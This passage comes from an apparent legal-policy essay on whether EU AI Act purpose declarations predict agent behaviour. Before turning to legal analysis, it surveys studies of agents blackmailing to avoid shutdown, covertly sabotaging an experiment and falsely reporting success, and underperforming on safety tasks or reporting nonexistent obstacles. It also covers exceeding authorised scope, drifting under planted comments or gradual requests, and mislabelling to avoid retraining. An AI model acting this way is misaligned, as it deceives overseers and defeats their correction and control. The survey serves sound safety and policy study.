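Most of the recent evidence comes from simulated businesses. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in areas such as customer support, travel and payments. The simulation met several of the conditions for a bounded task: the agents had a fixed set of tools, every trial began with fresh records, and software checked the final state. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but fulfilled all the requirements in only 66.8%.

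Checkable results are of little use if the reviewer reads only the agent's account of them. In one trial, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply and its sequence of actions passed the checks, and only the doubled balance of loyalty points revealed the mistake. For the four systems the researchers examined on this point, judging the replies alone would have overstated success by more than ten percentage points.

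The 91.2% probably understates how well such agents behave with ordinary customers, because some tasks included adversarial requests and the researchers counted forbidden attempts even when a tool rejected them. Still, violations in about one trial in eleven would be far too many for a payments department without enforced limits.

Many failures of narrow agents look like errors rather than rival goals. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests agents against written manuals, found that 49% to 67% of failures in each domain were omissions of a required call. Typically, an agent changed a record without first looking up the information the manual required. In the customer-service domains, the most common forbidden action was handing the customer over to a human too early. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in simulated customer service, and that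 the newest models they tested had far fewer violations than older ones. Over two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately on these structured tasks but hardly at all on open-ended research tasks. That fits the case for bounded tasks, though the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

Agents can exceed their authorisation even on short tasks with checkable results if limits aren't enforced. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 286 short tasks and deliberately left unauthorised actions technically possible. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. One agent, which had to find a sales target in its workspace, searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

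Those tasks all come from real cases in which an agent overstepped, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. The study also gives reason to doubt that trusted inputs would solve the problem. In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the environment contained a malicious instruction. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%, although this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the difference.

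*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks in which a declaration's goal and limits conflicted, because the only way to reach the stated objective was to leave the stated scope. Depending on the model, agents stayed within the scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Their instructions included both the objective and the scope, so no one could have predicted from the instructions alone which of the two an agent would follow.

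## Experiments on whether agents keep to their declared goals

The agents in ScopeBench had to break one part of their instructions to satisfy another. Other researchers have given agents a single clear goal and recorded whether they kept to it over long runs, under pressure, or when the task conflicted with values from the model's training. Most of these researchers tried to provoke failures in simulated companies. Their percentages are therefore much better evidence of which conditions lead agents to abandon their goals than of how often deployed agents do so.

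### Drift over long runs

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt stated one goal, such as maximising profits, and in every simulated quarter the agent bought and sold stocks. Meanwhile, news articles and emails from investors and staff argued for a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, though none of them instructed the agent to change its goal. Each stock suited only one of the two goals, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's purchases without relying on its own account of its motives:

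drift = share of budget in the right stocks without pressure − share under pressure

An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the prompt asked only for maximum profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Scores fell significantly when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Careful wording of the declared goal helped agents keep to it, which is a point in favour of declarations.

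In another version, the agent first had to pursue a subgoal that served its main goal, then return to the main goal after reaching a target. This tested whether the agent would come to treat the subgoal as an end in itself. All four agents drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. The researchers found signs that the agents were increasingly continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions.

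Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 held to the goal consistently in all the trading experiments. Something similar could happen when a provider upgrades an agent's model but keeps the agent's history.

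In a further experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A provider that corrects an agent's instructions during a job therefore can't assume the agent will follow them, even though the declaration is up to date.

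The evidence is limited because all the takeovers in the main test began from a single drifting run, and each trading experiment used only ten random variations. Some of the apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini left old holdings unsold until the prompt specified that the budget included them, and then it followed the goal reliably.

An agent can also drift because it no longer has its instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks with too much text for a model to process at once. When the text approaches the limit, the software running the agent has the model summarize it, discards the rest and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In one kind of task, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch without copying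 the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

The agent kept its goal after summarization, and it kept its progress because its files were still on disk. In recordings of real programmers working with agents, summaries omitted instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. Forcing earlier and more frequent summaries barely changed the task scores of the models that can process the most text at once, so a company that checks only the finished product might not notice that instructions were lost.

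This is a loss of information, not a change of goal. The agent may still comply with an omitted rule, since it may have no reason to copy the original. But unless the scaffold repeats the rules after every summary, the declared configuration may list three rules while the model's context contains only one.

### Text and requests that redirect the agent

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one standing rule in the system prompt, such as putting speed ahead of repeated security checks, and then twelve requests in a row. Comments in the code files argued against the rule. In that test, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but by the ninth request broke it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly ever broke it. How often text redirects an agent that reads it therefore depends on the model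 and on what the text argues for.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned rules that favoured convenience over security far more readily than rules that favoured security. It seems that training gave the models a preference for security and the comments prompted them to act on it. The company had declared a rule, and an attacker could steer the agent away from it by inventing a security concern, even though many people would approve of an agent that declines to write passwords into source code. Models don't always favour caution when they drop a rule, since Grok Code Fast 1 dropped a privacy rule when comments argued that the data were useful.

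The codebases were small, the rules forced an artificial choice between two options, and all three models date from 2025. OpenAI has since reported that its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra resists instructions planted in its inputs better than its predecessor, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

Users can also redirect an agent without changing its declared configuration. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 157 sequences of office requests. In most sequences, a simulated employee first asks for harmless edits and later for one that leaves a file in an unsafe state. The agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so least often (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often (92.9%).

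In such a case, the agent can depart from its declared purpose without forming a new goal, because it is doing what the employee asks. A company may truthfully declare that its agent maintains safety records, and the agent may still falsify one because a user led up to the request gradually. A low rate of unsafe changes is not always reassuring. With one scaffold, GPT-5.3 made the unsafe change in only 3.8% of cases, but it also carried out fewer of the harmless edits.

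### A stated goal and forbidden means

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models as email agents inside fictional companies. In one scenario, the system prompt gave the agent the goal of serving American interests. The agent then learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models, in most of their runs, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

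The researchers varied the motives separately. When the company's direction matched the agent's goal and nobody planned to replace the agent, blackmail almost disappeared. A conflict between the agent's goal and the company's new strategy could by itself lead to harmful conduct, including leaks of confidential documents. Adding explicit prohibitions to the instructions, such as a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, made blackmail much less common but did not stop it.

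This is an extreme form of the subgoal route. In its written reasoning, the agent typically argued that it could not serve American interests after being shut down, so it had to prevent the shutdown. The declared goal was accurate, and the agent could cite it as a justification, but knowing the goal was not enough to predict the means. The prohibitions were also part of the declared configuration, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

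Anthropic has since traced much of this conduct to a gap in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain that the safety training of its earlier models consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and then ran three tests, in which the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

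| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the model advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About zero |

The last kind of training resembled the tests least and used about a tenth as much text as the second. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for the model and stories about well-behaved AI systems together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

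These results are good news for safety, but they also show how little the declared configuration determines an agent's behavior. The agent had the same role, instructions and tools in every row of the table. Its misconduct fell from 22% to about zero because of differences in training that declarations do not normally describe and deployers cannot inspect.

A score near zero can also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like those in the test improved its test score without improving its conduct in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that kind of training, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues also say their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations nobody has tried.

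*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other failures in newer models. It placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent had objected on the model's behalf, and the project lead had replied that the decision was final. Each of twelve models went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the laboratory's experiment in 19 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported that the experiment had succeeded.

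Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team. The agent's objection probably came from training, as when an agent fills a gap in its instructions, but here the agent had a clear order and acted against it.

### When the description of a task changes the effort

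In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the main experiment in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation. One version presented the work as research on AI safety, the other as research on AI capabilities. The researchers counted how many items on a hidden marking scheme the model completed.

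Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, a relative drop of roughly 40%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference. Open refusals explain only a little of the gap, as OpenAI found by removing groups of runs one after another:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
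| Also without runs whose written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the lost work therefore came from runs in which the model voiced some doubt but neither refused nor recorded a decision to do less. In everyday use at OpenAI, researchers had seen Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

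The experiment bears on step 3 of the argument for declarations, which holds that an agent's conduct follows its declaration closely enough. Regulators are supposed to be able to predict what an agent will do from its purpose statement. Here, the description of the purpose changed what the agent did, by an amount nobody could have predicted from reading it. Suppose a provider had declared that an agent based on Astra "assists with AI safety research". The statement would have been true, and the list of tools and permissions could have been complete, but a regulator could not have learned from either that the agent would do much less than it would on the same code under another name. If the provider had upgraded from GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have kept the declaration word for word while the agent's behaviour changed.

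OpenAI couldn't have declared the problem before release either, unless it had run matched tasks. It first noticed the behaviour in August, when its staff complained. It later found that the gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One automated grader had scored hidden underperformance somewhat more favourably than a refusal or complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause.

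Of the five routes, this is a tendency from training that a particular kind of task reveals. Fresh copies of the model show it too, so no goal has to form during the run. Testers can therefore find it before release, but only with a test that compares the same work under different descriptions.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects researchers' views on why the model does this. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thinks the model is uncomfortable with tasks like training other models to evade safeguards and has no grand scheme to obstruct safety work. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that a well-aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The gap grew by half when the instructions told the model to be careful, though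 a company that added such a line to its agent's declared instructions would probably expect it to shrink.

Lynch and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026 when they asked models to judge other models' work. Each judge read a record in which an AI system had refused an order on ethical grounds, then labeled the system compliant or non-compliant with its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when it was told that the correct label would be used to train future models not to make such refusals. The rate was 16.7% when it was told that the wrong label would be used for that training instead.

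Only the stated use of the label had changed. The researchers had chosen records involving values that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other developers gave the wrong label in at most about 14% of calls. Better instructions also helped. With a strict definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%. In about three-quarters of calls it returned no valid label, mostly because it openly declined to choose, which is much better than a false answer for anyone relying on the labels.

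### Agents that exceed their scope

Two tests of whether agents stay within their authorised scope gave opposite results for the same pair of models. OpenAI built one of them after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. This test gives a model a task that is very hard or impossible to complete within its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

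The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran the other test in simulated computer networks. Financial Express reports that Astra completed attacks on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the scope of the task in its written reasoning before going beyond it. This looks like an agent widening its own scope, although the attacks may equally have begun as subgoals.

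AISI also found that the attacks became much rarer when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so a closed list in a declaration helps even before any software enforces it. But a regulator relying on OpenAI's test would have concluded that the newer model had solved the problem, while one relying on AISI's would have concluded that the problem had grown more than fourfold. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* maintains that its evaluations as a whole show Astra breaking restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

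Progress has not been steady since then. OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it handled complex tasks better but was worse at staying within users' limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used external services when doing so could be unsafe. It was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with restraint.

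### A modest job for an agent: Project Vend

In Project Vend, an Anthropic experiment that began in 2025, an agent ran a real shop and faced no ethical dilemma. Its job was to stock a small office vending machine, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the agent found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

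Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop in Anthropic's own offices did much better, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Lynch and colleagues report that the office shop was profitable by summer 2026.

Most of this looks like poor judgment rather than a rival goal. The discounts are harder to classify, because "please whoever is asking" would have predicted them better than "make a profit", and training a model to be helpful could well produce such a tendency. Whichever explanation is right, anyone could have written an accurate one-sentence declaration for this agent. That declaration would not have distinguished the shop that did well from the one that gave away a games console, because the difference came from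 the customers. A spending cap and a rule in the payment software against selling below cost would have prevented most of the losses, without anyone having to settle what the agent's operative goal was.

### Contrived scenarios, role-play and incompetence

Sceptics object that many of these scenarios are contrived, since an agent would rarely learn of its own shutdown and an executive's affair in the same batch of emails. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this for their 2026 cases. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing, and they warn against using the resulting rates to rank models. With only 20 runs per model, an observed rate of one in 20 is compatible with a wide range of true rates.

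That is a good reason not to apply the blackmail rates to an invoice agent, but it is a weaker objection to the results on Astra, because OpenAI's staff ran into the problem in their daily work before anyone designed an experiment. Some of the evidence that summaries lose instructions also came from real programmers' sessions, and Project Vend's customers were real people buying snacks.

Another reply is that the model may be playing a role. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, and a prompt about a threatened AI system with access to secrets resembles the opening of a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues think this is partly what happened. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had partly stopped acting as the character its safety training had shaped.

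This explains the conduct but doesn't make it harmless, because an email sent in character still reaches its recipient. Companies also routinely give their agents names and personalities. If the wholesaler called its invoice agent "Max from accounts", nobody would treat that part of the declared configuration as relevant to safety, yet names measurably affected the results in that test.

Tests can also understate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. In work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that its own results on Astra were much less informative because the model was aware of being tested. *OpenAI's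 Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about OpenAI's evidence. Some measured rates may therefore be too high because of role-play and others too low because of test awareness, and no one has yet shown which effect is larger.

The third reply, that many departures are mistakes, is often right. In Saebo and colleagues' experiments, some agents broke a rule more and more often even without comments arguing against it. A second check, which looked only for deliberate violations, did not confirm these violations, so the agents had probably just failed to apply the rule. Misread instructions explain part of the drift in the trading simulation, and poor judgment explains most of the departures in Project Vend.

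A mistake still counts against step 3, since the wholesaler loses the same money whether its agent misread a rule or disregarded it. Such mistakes should keep declining, because models have become much better at running a shop and holding to a trading goal. Astra's hidden underperformance, however, appeared in the newer, more capable model but not in its predecessor. Anyone who expects better models to make declarations reliable would need to explain why that should hold for tendencies that training itself introduces.

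### How common departures are in ordinary use

OpenAI's records of its employees' everyday coding requests give a better indication of how often agents depart from their declared goals in ordinary use than the laboratory rates do, because the researchers chose situations in which departures were likely. According to thezvi, Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Open refusals were more common, at 1.63% and 0.56% respectively, according to IT之家.

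The figures for hidden withholding are probably too low. In the controlled experiment, most of the gap remained after the researchers removed every run with an explicit decision to withhold, so counting such decisions misses most of the effect. On the other hand, withholding may be rarer in work such as invoicing, which seldom raises the ethical doubts that AI research does. The figures also cover only one model at one company and one kind of departure, leaving out ordinary errors, forgotten rules and unrequested extra work.

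The evidence suggests that deliberate-looking departures are rare in everyday work, probably well below 1% of requests for a leading model, and that errors and lost instructions are much more common. Even rare departures matter when agents handle many requests. If a company's agents handled 1,000 requests a day and the lower of OpenAI's two rates applied, there would be about one hidden departure a day.

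A deployer that relies on its agents' own reports to count departures from their declared goals may miss some of them. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

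## Whether the law's other concepts catch what declarations miss

Agents sometimes depart from their declarations, so the argument for relying on declarations needs its fourth step, that other legal tools cover those cases. EU law has at least five such tools: the rules on foreseeable misuse, substantial modification, monitoring after sale, product liability and the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules assuming that a person causes the problem, so a case that no person caused is a good test of them.

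The furniture wholesaler needs a delivery driver. Its personnel manager tells the document assistant to help fill the vacancy by drafting the advertisement, answering applicants' emails and filing their applications. In all its materials, the assistant's provider rules out using it to evaluate job applicants. In the second week, the assistant adds a table to its daily report that ranks the applicants. Nobody asked for the table or changed the assistant's instructions, tools or permissions. The recruiters find the table useful and invite the top five applicants to interviews, and the applicant in 140th place never learns that a ranking exists.

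Nannini and colleagues write that an agent that ranks candidates falls under the AI Act's employment category "regardless of how its provider characterises the technology". But this provider could reply that it excluded the use itself rather than just relabelling the technology. The assistant would still not be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, which make the provider's stated purpose decisive. Article 25 gives the wholesaler a provider's duties only if the wholesaler changed that purpose.

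### Whether anyone misused the assistant

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems (point 13 of *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions).

Misuse is thus a kind of use, and the personnel manager used the assistant only for drafting, correspondence and filing. The recruiters fit the concept better, because people predictably over-trust a convenient list, and the provider excluded choosing interviewees from one. On this reading, the misuse began when the recruiters followed the ranking. That would cover the harm to the applicant, but it would put the blame on people who didn't create the list. It also wouldn't apply if the assistant had sent the invitations by itself.

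The definition's words about other systems might cover more cases. Suppose the wholesaler's email agent had forwarded the applications with a note asking for "the best ones". The email agent would then have caused the assistant to act outside its purpose, which the definition plausibly covers. In the actual case, the assistant dealt only with a mailbox and a folder, and a regulator could hardly argue that the mail server caused the ranking.

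Even a generous reading would not help much, because Article 9 binds only providers of high-risk systems, even if this provider could easily have predicted the ranking. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of general platforms that don't restrict permitted uses to design for the strictest class they can foresee, but this provider has already excluded hiring.

### Three kinds of change while an agent runs

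Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The definition doesn't specify who has to make the change, so it could include one that arises within the agent. Nannini and colleagues consider this the central regulatory problem with agents, and distinguish three kinds of change:

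| Kind of change | What happens | Is it a substantial modification? | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | The agent chooses among documented tools, learns from the text of one session or looks up documents | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it | The assistant sorts applications by date |
| Continued learning | The agent updates its model with data from everyday use | Possibly, if the first assessment did not cover it | The assistant learns from recruiters' past choices and begins to score new applicants |
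| Emergent drift | The agent combines tools in new ways, builds up memory that alters its behaviour, extends its scope or evades oversight | Hard to tell, because the provider may not be able to detect or describe the change | The assistant uses its file search and its table function to produce a ranking |

The vacancy case is emergent drift, though the provider might call it anticipated adaptation because its documents list both the file search and the table function. Nannini and colleagues use that term only for behaviour whose risks the provider has assessed, and testing the two tools separately doesn't show what an agent will do with both.

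Ferrario describes substantial modification as the point at which the law treats an updated system as new and requires another assessment. When a provider releases an update, that point has a date and a version number. It is hard to identify when the assistant's behavior varies from day to day. For example, the assistant may rank applicants in a table on Tuesday, leave the table out on Wednesday and produce it again on Thursday.

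The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product law, has a more practical test for software, written for firmware updates and patches. According to Nannini and colleagues, a software change is substantial if it alters the product's functions in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Whoever made the change becomes the manufacturer. The assistant arguably meets the first two conditions, but the wholesaler only went on using it, and no person made the change.

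The vacancy case also fails because there is no assessed state from which the assistant could have departed. The assistant wasn't high-risk, so nobody carried out a conformity assessment.

The result is almost the reverse for an agent sold as a hiring tool. Suppose its provider declares that it ranks drivers by experience and licence class, but during use it begins to favour applicants who live near the depot. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider that can't detect such drift can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully be sold in the EU. If they are right, the Act is strict about these agents, because the provider has to show that the agent has stayed within its assessed limits even if it has no way to detect drift.

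The ban depends on drift being "untraceable", so it would cover fewer cases as record-keeping improves. Suppose that, in the provider's tests, the agent used an undeclared criterion in one run in 1,000, and that a later check of 1,000 runs finds three such cases. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so the provider can't tell whether the agent has drifted. If it had saved the agent's memory, tools and rules at release, it could run the same applications through both versions and compare the results. Nannini and colleagues cite research that has already measured drift in groups of agents, although that drift followed irregular paths that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect.

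They wrote in April 2026 that their conclusion was already the legal position, but the high-risk requirements for a hiring agent will not apply until December 2027. The requirements are also qualified. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and Article 14 requires oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a court could accept that a provider with good monitoring will still miss some drift.

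### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring suits the vacancy case better than the other concepts in one respect, because it doesn't depend on finding someone who changed or misused the system. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. The Act's wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, requires them to do this throughout a system's lifetime, in a way that lets them evaluate whether it still complies. One of the Act's recitals, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes monitoring as key to dealing with systems that continue to "learn" after sale.

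A provider that regularly sampled the assistant's reports would soon find the rankings if it looked for them. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that measure, an assistant that files every application correctly and also ranks the applicants performs perfectly. The provider therefore has to check for things the system was never supposed to do, which is harder to plan than counting misfiled documents.

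The provider also needs data, but the reports are on the wholesaler's computers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act places few duties on deployers, although their choices of tools and permissions shape what an agent does. Even the deployer of a high-risk system, who must keep logs and monitor it, bases that monitoring on the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention unrequested rankings, the deployer has little reason to look for them. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to implement all the recommended oversight measures.

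Providers must also report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), these include any malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, which would cover a ranking that systematically placed women lower. But only providers of high-risk systems and of systemic-risk models have this duty, and only once they can establish a causal link. The ranking might have come from the model's training, the manager's words "help fill the vacancy", the assistant's memory or a sentence in someone's CV. The model's developer, the assistant's provider and the wholesaler each hold part of the evidence.

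None of these duties applies to an assistant outside the high-risk class. An authority can still investigate an AI system that presents a risk, and anyone can complain to the authority, but the applicant in 140th place doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Individuals can't sue under the AI Act, but they can under discrimination law. Nannini and colleagues note that data protection law also restricts automated decisions in recruitment. Both laws apply whatever purpose the provider declared, although the data protection rule may depend on how much the recruiters decided for themselves.

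### Liability for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) assigns liability after a product has caused damage. It will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

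This is the clearest answer in EU law to who is responsible when an agent departs from its declaration by itself. If a household agent told to save electricity switches off a freezer and ruins its contents, the owner could have a claim even though the manufacturer never intended the agent to control the freezer.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Its recitals exclude discrimination and purely financial loss, so the rejected driver would get nothing under it. The wholesaler would also get nothing if its invoice agent paid a thief, because only natural persons can claim. Both would have to rely on contracts and national law.

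Soares reports Gianmarco Gori's point that manufacturers can also defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will. Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. The defence makes sense when a thief takes a prototype from a factory, but it is less convincing when an agent gets out of a test, because the company gave the agent its task and tools and built the enclosure.

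Liability also works only if someone can pay. Nannini and colleagues suggest that an agent's risks may change faster than insurers can recalculate them, and that this explains why traditional insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Without insurance, a small provider could be liable for far more than it owns.

### Duties on the developers of models

The systemic-risk rules for the most capable models don't depend on a stated purpose. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers must address, including loss of control and cyber offence. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. By the summer of 2026, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

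The Code comes closer than any other EU instrument to addressing an agent's operative goal. Faroldi notes that it treats some of a model's tendencies as sources of risk, including misalignment with human intent, deception, "lawlessness" and resistance to having its goals modified. Developers have to test their models with tools and scaffolds attached. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the Act's most significant response to agents that perform their tasks unreliably. They give the example of a developer that lets an agent handle customer requests over a long period to see whether it begins to take unintended actions.

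One unrequested ranking of delivery drivers is far too small to be a systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the tendency came from the model, the same rankings might appear at thousands of employers, and the impact could be significant. But older models can rank applicants too, so the risk probably wouldn't be specific to the most advanced ones. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that discrimination is not among the risks that every signatory must assess.

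### How deep the gap goes

Faroldi thinks the problem is product-style risk assessment itself, not any single definition. He says such assessment assumes a defined and stable purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can calculate. He argues that none of these assumptions holds for general agents, and that better data or more careful testing cannot help.

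Faroldi's argument about purpose is convincing for general assistants. "Helping users" is too broad to identify any risks, and a narrower statement misdescribes a product that people buy because it can do almost anything. The vacancy case supports him, since the exclusion of hiring accurately described what the provider wanted but not what the assistant would do. The argument is much weaker for an invoice agent with four tools, and Faroldi accepts that risk assessment still works for agents in closed settings.

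On misuse, Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, which people can misuse in only a few ways, with a coding agent that can chain actions in sequences no developer anticipated. Although nobody can list all those sequences, a provider can list the outcomes that matter, such as ranking people or deleting records, and test whether the agent produces them by any route. The wholesaler's provider could easily have foreseen that an assistant handling job applications might produce an unrequested ranking, but it had no legal duty to check. Lawmakers could impose one without first solving the conceptual problem Faroldi describes.

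His argument about calculable harm is stronger, because an agent can change the conditions under which its risks were measured. If recruiters follow the assistant's ranking and the assistant stores their decisions, each round of hiring influences the next. Enforced limits can cap some losses, such as those from the invoice agent's payments, even when nobody knows the probabilities, but a company can't put a cap in euros on an unfair ranking.

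Faroldi also claims that the systemic-risk rules have the same faults because they still rely on foreseeing harm before release. This is only partly true, because Article 3(65) covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so an effect that nobody foresaw counts once it has happened, and the Code requires monitoring after release. His objection to filters that check a model's inputs and outputs is stronger. Opening a file, noting an applicant's years of experience and sorting a table are each harmless, so a filter that examined these steps one at a time would have no basis for blocking the ranking.

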